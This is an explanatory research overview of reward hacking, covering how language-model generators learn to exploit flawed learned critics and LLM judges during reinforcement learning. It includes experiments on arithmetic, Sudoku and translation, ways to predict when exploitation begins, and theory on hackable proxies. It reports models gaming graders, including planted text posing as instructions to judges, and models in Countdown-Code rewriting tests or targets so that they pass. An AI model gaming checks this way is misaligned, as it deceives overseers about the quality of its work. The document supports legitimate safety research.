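# Generators that exploit a learned critic, and whether counterfactual training and other checks prevent it

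## What does it mean for a generator to exploit a learned critic?

Developers often train one AI model, called the generator or student, by having a second model, the critic, grade its work. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce the outputs that earned high rewards. A generator exploits its critic when it learns to produce work that the critic wrongly accepts, so that its grades rise while its real ability does not.

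*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows this pattern in an experiment with GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school math word problems. The generator, a small Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote worked solutions. The critic, a Qwen2.5 model twice that size, was given each problem and solution but no answer key, and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The more probability it put on "yes", the larger the generator's reward. Over 150 training steps, the share of solutions the critic accepted rose from 69% to 90% on 200 problems kept out of training. The share that were actually correct went from 61% to 59%, which is not a detectable change with 200 problems.

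The student could still improve, but training on the critic's grades did not achieve this. When Wang repeated the recipe with the answer key in place of the critic, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). Someone watching only the training run with the critic could have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the student's randomly sampled answers rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. At an early point in training that Wang checked, most of that rise came from the student sampling its already favoured answers more often, and the accuracy of its favoured answers had not detectably improved.

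The accepted mistakes look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the question is how many they drew altogether. The same student, this time under a stronger critic with 7 billion parameters, correctly found 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The critic gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

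Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a much wider gap on the same problems. There a model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Its pass rate went from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was that low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's written reasoning, so the size of the gap is not typical, but the arithmetic behind it is general:

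acceptance rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, the critic accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Since 20.9% of the answers were right, the overall pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or about 72%. After training, the false-positive rate rose to about 91%, which is enough to raise the pass rate above 90% even with no additional correct answers. Zhou's explanation is that a critic with no answer key scores how plausible a solution looks.

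### Why the grader is a model at all

School arithmetic doesn't require a learned critic, since a short program can compare the final number with the answer key. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists such rule-based checks as the default choice for mathematical reasoning. Researchers still study learned critics on arithmetic because the answer key lets them see when a generator exploits the critic.

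Most of what people want from a language model has no answer key. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. That question has no factual answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. People can judge poems, but training requires a great many judgments. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give the usual reasons for having a model judge instead: human feedback does not scale, and automatic checkers tend to be narrow.

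A rubric can list the criteria for a good answer to a medical question, but a grader still has to decide whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific prompts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the grader. The reward it gave rose sharply in both fields. Scores from a more reliable panel of graders, which was not used in training, rose much less and soon levelled off. So some of the gain was real, and exploitation accounted for part of the rest.

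Showing that a generator exploits its critic requires two measurements. The proxy score is the grade from the critic used in training. The gold standard is a better measure that is kept out of training, such as an answer key, a stronger judge or a human assessment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the comparison easier by using one large critic in place of human judges. The large critic labelled pairs of responses, smaller critics were trained on those labels, and both scores could be measured throughout optimisation. The comparison is harder outside the laboratory, where *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the gold reward as a quantity that nobody ever observes.

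Gold standards also have errors. Wang checked 300 solutions that the critic had accepted and the answer-reading program had marked wrong, and found that the program had made a mistake on 5.7% of them, far too few to explain the result.

Training against a flawed critic sometimes works. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments in which an exact checker scored every output alongside the critic under test. With one flawed critic, the critic's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same starting student against an LLM judge raised the true score to 0.865, almost as high as training on the exact checker (0.871). Whether a critic's mistakes do damage depends on whether the student can reach the outputs that the critic misjudges.

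### How a critic learns to score

The commonest training material for a critic is a set of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. The critic is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into a single number. Training adjusts it until the numbers predict the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula:

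P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the critic assigns equal probability to both responses. At a margin of 2, it gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.13 at a margin of 2. If the annotator chose B, the penalty at a margin of 2 is 2.13, and training pushes the margin down towards 0 and then below it.

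The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a score has no meaning on its own, and a high score does not show that a response is correct. The preferred response in a pair may simply be the less wrong of two wrong ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions that the labels themselves are judgments made under time pressure and ambiguity, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A critic that fits such labels perfectly will also reward confidence.

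A critic can be highly accurate on test data and still be a poor one to train a generator against. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a critic to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples, individually labelled valid or invalid. They labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, all ending in the digit 7, and ensured that no other grid ended in 7. The critic classified 99.3% of test grids correctly. A generator trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7 and earned rewards above 0.8, although fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

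The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) separates scalar reward models, which return only a score, from generative ones, which write a critique. The usual generative critic is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model with instructions on how to grade, which may explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. A judge needs no preference data of its own, and people can inspect its written reasons. Wang's critic doesn't fit neatly into either category. It was an LLM judge with no special training in grading, but it wrote no critique, and the reward came from how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". It still counts as a learned critic because its standards come from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

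### How the generator is optimised against the score

The simplest method, best-of-n selection, leaves the generator unchanged. A developer draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them with the critic, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the critic overrates some kind of mistake, a larger n makes it more likely that at least one output contains that mistake. Zhou again found inflated pass rates with selection alone, in programming and competition mathematics.

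Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Wang's experiment uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of outputs and the critic scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the solutions receive +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. An update then makes the first solution more probable and the last less probable, within limits on how far any one step can go. The calculation doesn't use the gold standard, so the update is the same even if the solution that scored 0.9 contains the faulty sum and the one that scored 0.1 is correct.

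As updates accumulate, the generator moves away from the model it started as. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of [log P_now(output) − log P_start(output)], over outputs drawn from the current generator

The KL divergence between the current generator and the starting one is zero when both give every output the same probability. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and a divergence of 1 nat means that the current generator's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start. Many training recipes, though not Wang's, subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the generator near the kind of output on which the critic learned to grade.

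Best-of-n selection changes the distribution of outputs, so it also has a KL divergence. The standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as an upper bound that is not always exact. Even exact values would not make best-of-n comparable with reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for a similar effect on the scores. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

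The critic that matters for exploitation is the learned evaluator that assigns the reward, but "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the critic is a value model that estimates from a partly written output how much reward is still to come. The algorithm uses that estimate as a baseline to tell whether an output did better or worse than expected. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GRPO replaces the value model with the group average, which is why the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that GRPO "foregoes the critic model". A GRPO run can still get all its rewards from a learned evaluator, as Wang's did.

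### What would count as understanding

A student can get a high proxy score by learning arithmetic or by learning to produce answers that only look right. A single correct answer does not distinguish the two either, because it may come from memory or luck. A workable definition of real understanding is that the student's output stays correct when the problem changes in ways that matter and is unaffected by other changes.

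In the earlier problem about pictures, if Quincy draws 30 more than Peter instead of 20 more, the total becomes 5 + 8 + 38 = 51, and a student that understands the problem should answer 51. If Randy becomes Rosa, or the pictures become paintings, the answer should still be 41. A student that always answers 41 fails on the first kind of change, and one that changes its answer because of the new name fails on the second. The same test works for critics. Correcting 31 to 41 in the student's solution should change the critic's verdict, but rewording the solution in a more assured tone should not.

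Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and applies to a range of problems, so a student may have it for sums of three numbers but not for fractions. The test for it measures behaviour, so passing doesn't show whether a model has any inner experience.

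## How does training find a critic's mistakes?

Training finds a critic's mistakes through chance and repetition. A generator produces many outputs, and some contain an error that the critic fails to detect. The critic gives those outputs high scores, so the update makes similar outputs more likely. The next batch contains more of them, they also score highly, and the process repeats.

A generator can exploit a critic without intending to cheat or even representing that the critic exists. The student that answered 31 instead of 41 in the problem about pictures may have just made an addition error.

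Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this cycle makes a generator worse. They assume a fixed critic that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. In that case:

share of outputs that are correct = acceptance rate × (1 − share of accepted outputs that are wrong)

Suppose the critic accepts 70% of outputs and 20% of those are wrong, so 56% of all outputs are both accepted and correct. Training then raises the acceptance rate to 80%. If 30% of the accepted outputs are now wrong, the share that is both accepted and correct is still 56%. If 35% are wrong, it falls to 52%, even though the average reward has gone up.

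Two effects change the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to that share, so as it grows, it tends to grow further. Second, learning from correct outputs also affects how common errors are. The features that distinguish correct outputs from rejected ones, such as a confident layout, may be even more typical of accepted errors. Learning those features then promotes the errors most. But this second effect can also work against errors, and Moya and colleagues show that it can then outweigh the first and shrink their share.

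They also prove that the training record alone is not enough to find the errors, because the prompts, outputs and verdicts would be the same if every accepted output had been correct. Finding the errors requires information about correctness that did not come from the critic.

### Where the critic's mistakes come from

Pang and colleagues traced critics' errors to three sources and built a Sudoku example of each. Noisy labels produced the critic that favoured grids ending in 7. It accepted all 1,000 invalid grids with that ending that they tested. Only 0.1% of the correct reference completions end in 7, so little pushed the generator toward such grids until the critic rewarded them.

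A critic can also make mistakes when every label is correct. In another of their datasets, 99.9% of the invalid grids happened to repeat a digit in the last nine cells. A critic trained on that data classified 99.9% of test grids correctly, largely by detecting this repetition. Early in training, the generator produced about 133,000 grids without it. The critic gave them an average reward above 0.98, although 92.8% were invalid. The absence of repetition is a spurious attribute, a feature that accompanies good outputs in the data without making them good.

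The same thing happened with real translations from Chinese to English. Expert annotators had marked errors word by word, and 98.3% of the occurrences of one punctuation mark were outside any marked error. The critic learned to reward the mark wherever it appeared, and the generator came to use it in more than three quarters of its translations. The generator's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human reference translations, never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a generator trained only to imitate good translations.

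The last source of mistakes is output unlike anything in the critic's training data. When every training grid ended in 1, the critic wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending and 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The generator's rewards rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. In a summarisation task, the critic judged whether summaries were faithful to news articles, but its training data had no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). Summaries of one or two tokens contain so little information that they can hardly be unfaithful, and the generator learned to write them more than 90% of the time.

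This last kind of error tends to get worse as training goes on, because the updates move the generator's outputs further from those the critic learned from. The obvious response is to retrain the critic on newer outputs, but that has its own complications.

Generators pick up some spurious attributes faster than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an LLM judge by adding a bonus whenever an output showed a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They separately tracked the judge's score without the bonus. The generator exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and task, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

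The timing depended on how common the feature was in successful outputs compared with unsuccessful ones, which Wang and colleagues measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The two features that were slightly more common in successful outputs rose sharply at steps 68 and 116, while the two that were much rarer in successful outputs took 460 and 478 steps. This is probably because ordinary learning reinforces features that are more common in successful outputs, so the generator already produces them often by the time the bonus matters. Six runs are too few to confirm this, but the pattern fits the Sudoku and translation results.

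### Which mistake the generator exploits first

A critic may have many flaws, and a generator can exploit only those it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure, which a developer can measure before training starts:

exposure = responses per step × rate at which the generator produces the pattern × critic's false-positive rate on it

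Suppose a training step uses 256 responses. If a pattern appears in 4% of them and the critic accepts it 60% of the time, it receives 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses, but that the critic accepts 90% of the time, receives about 0.7. The generator should therefore learn the more common pattern first, even though the critic is more likely to accept the rarer one.

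To test this, Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Seven models served as judges across the experiments. Each judge compared the generator's answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. They tracked 14 response patterns that contained no real mathematics, such as stray symbols, empty claims to be correct and text posing as instructions to the grader. They measured each judge's false-positive rates by submitting an example of every pattern on 471 problems.

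Only 19 of the original generator's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers added the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting generators. A judge's false-positive rates stayed the same while how often the generator used each pattern varied, so the two influences can be separated.

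There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three controls with nothing planted. Exploitation counted as started when wrong but accepted outputs of one pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, which happened in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure's top-ranked pattern was exploited first, in those runs and in ten more with predictions recorded in advance.

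| Measure used to predict the first exploited pattern | Main runs with exploitation | Runs with two planted patterns | Runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate. For the runs with two planted patterns, the researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would be exploited first and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in every one of these runs.

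The runs with a blocked pattern simulate a developer patching a known flaw with a fixed rule. In two of these runs, the rule rejected the pattern that the generator had exploited first in the matching main run. The generator then began exploiting a different pattern, only 10 steps later than exploitation had begun in the main run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

A judge's accuracy on the generator's normal responses poorly predicted its risk of being exploited. One judge had been fine-tuned by its developers from another to check answers. It was more accurate than the original judge on normal responses (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the generator exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

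Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The 12 first-exploited patterns and two later ones had each received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, so a pattern that receives rewards twice as fast should be exploited in about half the time. The fitted curve gives about 90 steps for an exposure of 3 and 45 for an exposure of 6. In the main runs, exploitation did not begin for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

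A measurement taken at the start can't predict everything that follows. Once one pattern fills most of a group, a second pattern can gain on it only if the judge accepts the second even more often. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern with the lower exposure had overtaken the other by step 300, and each time it had the higher false-positive rate.

The evidence for exposure is strongest for predicting which listed pattern the generator exploits first. The false-positive rate alone predicted nearly as well whether the generator would exploit a given pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one 97% of the time by exposure and 94% of the time by false-positive rate. The evidence comes from one small generator with planted habits. The three control runs showed no exploitation, and the effect of a larger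 dose was suggestive but not statistically clear (p = 0.056).

An audit like this can cover only patterns that someone has thought to list, and ordinary mistakes are harder to list than meaningless strings. Training can also find ordinary mistakes without a rare discovery. At the rates in Zhou's experiment with suppressed reasoning, the first training batch of 256 would contain about 132 wrong answers that the critic accepts.

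### Why hard problems carry more risk

Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on hard problems, which the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They ran 12 matched pairs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the generator exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

The way GRPO turns scores into updates helps to explain this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a problem, and each accepted response earns 1 while the others earn 0. The group's average is q, so an accepted response is 1 − q above it. The standard deviation is sqrt(8q(1 − q)/7), in the version of the formula that divides by seven instead of eight. GRPO divides one by the other:

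advantage of an accepted response = (1 − q) / sqrt(8q(1 − q)/7) = sqrt(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts one of the eight responses, q is 0.125 and the advantage is sqrt(6.125), or about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 0.75 and the advantage is sqrt(0.292), or about 0.54. An error that is the only accepted response in its group therefore gets more than four times the advantage of one accepted along with five other responses. In the runs, the judges that proved vulnerable initially accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted error on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

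GRPO also makes rejected responses less likely, so its effect on a pattern depends on whether the judge accepts that pattern more often than the average response. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the updates on balance promote it where the judge accepts 20% of all responses, but suppress it where the judge accepts 65%. This would explain why some patterns on easy problems never became common despite exposures as high as 9.4.

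Difficulty may be only part of the explanation. The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, and the researchers did not repeat the training with problems from only one collection.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Exposure concerns the start of exploitation. Gao and colleagues had earlier measured what happens to quality over the whole course of optimisation. Their gold standard was a critic with 6 billion parameters, and the critics they optimised against had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator:

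best-of-n selection: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting generator's score is set to zero. The coefficient a measures how much early optimisation helps, and b measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the critic and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the formula gives a peak gold score of a²/(4b) at d = a/(2b).

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at d = 4. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. If a better critic halves b to 0.1, the peak moves to d = 5 and the gold score there doubles to 2.5. Larger critics did have smaller values of b in the experiments.

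Best-of-n slows down naturally because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In the illustration, falling back to 0.8 would take about 24 million outputs per prompt. Reinforcement learning doesn't slow down in this way, because each update starts from the result of the last one. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), but it breaks down very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

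The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

If the critic's score were the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the critic's score would be real, and further selection would never lower quality. This kind of noise doesn't explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the critic was trained on. Such outputs are also a source of error in the Sudoku experiments.

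*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives another possible reason. Noise alone can lower true quality if it has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. In simulations of best-of-n, true quality kept rising with n when the critic's errors followed a normal distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, it peaked in most cases at an n between 100 and 1,000 and then declined, because the top-scoring output increasingly ranked first due to a huge error. The paper's main argument is that a KL penalty does not protect reinforcement learning against such errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the most severe form of the failure for one broad class of reward distributions.

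Later experiments have extended the original curves and corrected parts of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train a generator directly on preference data, with no separate critic, also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too.

The original study found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data used to train the critic, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives one. The best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the critic. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The rule also implies that a developer should allow more KL divergence when the critic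 has more data, instead of using one fixed limit. The rule fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, but with the smallest critic a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed generator and did not test the rule on a generator being trained.

Generator size may matter more than it first appeared. In the 2022 experiments, generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing generators against LLM judges and rated the stories with a larger judge. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. Smaller generators were still near their peak when the recorded runs ended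 at about step 460. This may be because larger generators find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though these runs don't establish that.

Holding a generator close to its starting point can also limit how much it improves. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest restraint they tried. The generator under the strongest restraint hardly moved from its starting point, so it avoided the decline but also missed most of the improvement.

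These curves are only as reliable as the gold standard used to produce them. In one of the story-writing runs, 94% of the outputs at the generator's highest-rated point began with the same line. The larger judge still rated them highly, but human readers might not have.

### Predicting when exploitation takes over

The overoptimisation curves use KL divergence, which a developer can measure only by training the generator. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of exploitation beforehand. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs exploit a loophole. Their data come from 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, where the loopholes were in the automatic tests and not in a learned critic. The results therefore concern how exploitation spreads once a loophole exists, and provide little evidence about how learned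 critics come to have loopholes.

SimHack replaces the language model with a small table of probabilities. For each problem, it stores the probability that an output solves it, exploits the loophole or does neither. A simulated training step samples outputs from these probabilities and compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities, including those for problems outside the current batch, since a trick learned on one problem can carry over to others. The researchers fit the size of these adjustments to a few real runs.

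After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted the onset for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Five real runs of each recipe predicted further runs less accurately, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between repeated runs.

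The generator's initial rate of exploitation did not predict onset on its own. Some generators that exploited the loophole more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. This doesn't contradict the exposure result, which compared patterns within runs with the same recipe, whereas Deng and colleagues varied the recipe. Drawing more outputs per problem made onset earlier, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

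Onset also came earlier when easy problems were presented first. The researchers suggest that this ordering concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct outputs compete with the exploits. This is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantage, since an accepted exploit gets its largest advantage when few other outputs in its group succeed. The researchers used SimHack to choose four better orderings of the same problems and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the rate of correct code without exploitation before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

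Warning signs can also appear during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a signal, obtained by probing the model, that crossed its warning threshold at about step 124 on average, about 40 steps before exploitation became frequent.

SimHack has to learn from runs in which the exploits are already labelled. In the programming experiments, a program could label them by running the code against a full set of tests. With a learned critic, the exploits are outputs that the critic accepted, so labelling them requires a separate gold standard.

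## How far does the comparison with reward hacking in reinforcement learning hold?

The best-known case of reward hacking involves no learned critic. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it did this instead of finishing the race. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

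The boat's score in CoastRunners and the critic in Wang's arithmetic experiment both gave high rewards to behaviour that the designers did not want, and training made that behaviour more common. They were flawed in different ways. The game counted the targets correctly, but the researchers wrongly assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. Wang's critic was meant to judge whether the final answer was correct, which was the right thing to measure, but its judgements were often wrong.

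This affects how easily someone can repair the flaw. Anyone can read the game's scoring rule, see that it awards points for hitting targets, and rewrite it. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to a goal, and notes that such bonuses can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus depends on the change in a measure of progress. If a boat earns 10 points for moving from the 40% mark of the course to the 50% mark, it loses 10 for going back, so circling back to the same spot earns nothing overall if later points count as much as earlier ones.

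A learned critic has no such rule to rewrite. Its standards are spread across millions or billions of parameters, so developers find its mistakes mainly by trying outputs on it, and they can't know when they have found them all. Patching the known mistakes may not help for long, since the generator in Lyu and colleagues' experiment switched to another pattern soon after a fixed rule blocked the first.

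A learned critic's flaws can also change when it is retrained. Retraining changes parameters that the critic uses to score every output, so correcting one mistake can introduce another. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the agent can keep earning points in the lagoon until someone edits the game, no matter how long it trains.

These differences are between written and learned evaluators, and both kinds appear in older reinforcement learning and in language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but tricked a learned critic by placing itself between the object and the camera. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a classic set of reinforcement learning safety tests as text, and language models also exploited the written rules in that version.

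### A definition that covers both

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that applies to any proxy, written or learned. They compare policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving, such as a generator's probabilities for all its possible outputs. A proxy is hackable if the available policies include two, P and Q, for which

proxy reward of Q > proxy reward of P, and true reward of Q < true reward of P

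Both rewards are averages over everything the policy does. Switching from P to Q then looks like progress but makes the results worse.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The table compares three policies under two incomplete proxies.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy counting only the attic | Proxy counting the attic and bedroom |
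|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. Under the other proxy, these two policies score the same, and no switch among the three policies raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The same holds for all eight combinations of rooms.

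That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen on three days out of four and does nothing on the fourth. Its average true reward is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and its average reward under the second proxy is 0.75. Cleaning the attic every day instead raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so this proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all proxies are hackable. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose their actions at random, only if it ranks every pair of policies in the same order as the true reward. The same condition applies when considering only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

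If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result gives no reason to think that training a critic on human comparisons will produce one.

A language model samples its outputs, so it is a stochastic policy. But the theorem by Skalse and colleagues may not strictly cover the policies that a particular network can represent, because the network may not be able to vary its behaviour in every direction. For infinite sets of policies with that limitation, they give one example where an unhackable proxy exists and another where the same proxy fails. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

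A proxy can be hackable even if training never finds the exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with hand-made proxies in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Their definition also counts policies that no realistic training run would reach, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change and gets no credit for it. Predicting what a generator will exploit requires information about what it tends to produce, which the exposure measure includes.

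Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the original definition too restrictive. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the 2022 definition.

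If the reference policy is the starting generator, the threshold separates two results that both look like exploitation. Wang's student did not become detectably less accurate, so that run does not clearly cross the threshold. The true score fell in one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, so that run does cross it. Strictly, the definition concerns the policy with the highest possible proxy score, which neither run necessarily reached.

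### A programmed check that the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program as the evaluator. The researchers gave language models a set of numbers and a target, and asked for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The problem and the test were in separate files, and the models could change both. They could therefore earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. A separate program checked each expression against the original problem, which gave an exact true reward that the researchers kept out of training.

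Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to exploit loopholes. The other six got better at the actual task, even though they had access to the same loopholes.

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. The researchers did this with solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, collecting about 16,000 and keeping the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were cheats. After this fine-tuning, most of the models that had not cheated before began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

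The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, varying the share of cheats in each set. With 10% or 20% cheats, exploitation began earlier than with 5%. In one model, all three shares led to a cheating rate of about 80%, while in the other two the 5% share led to less cheating.

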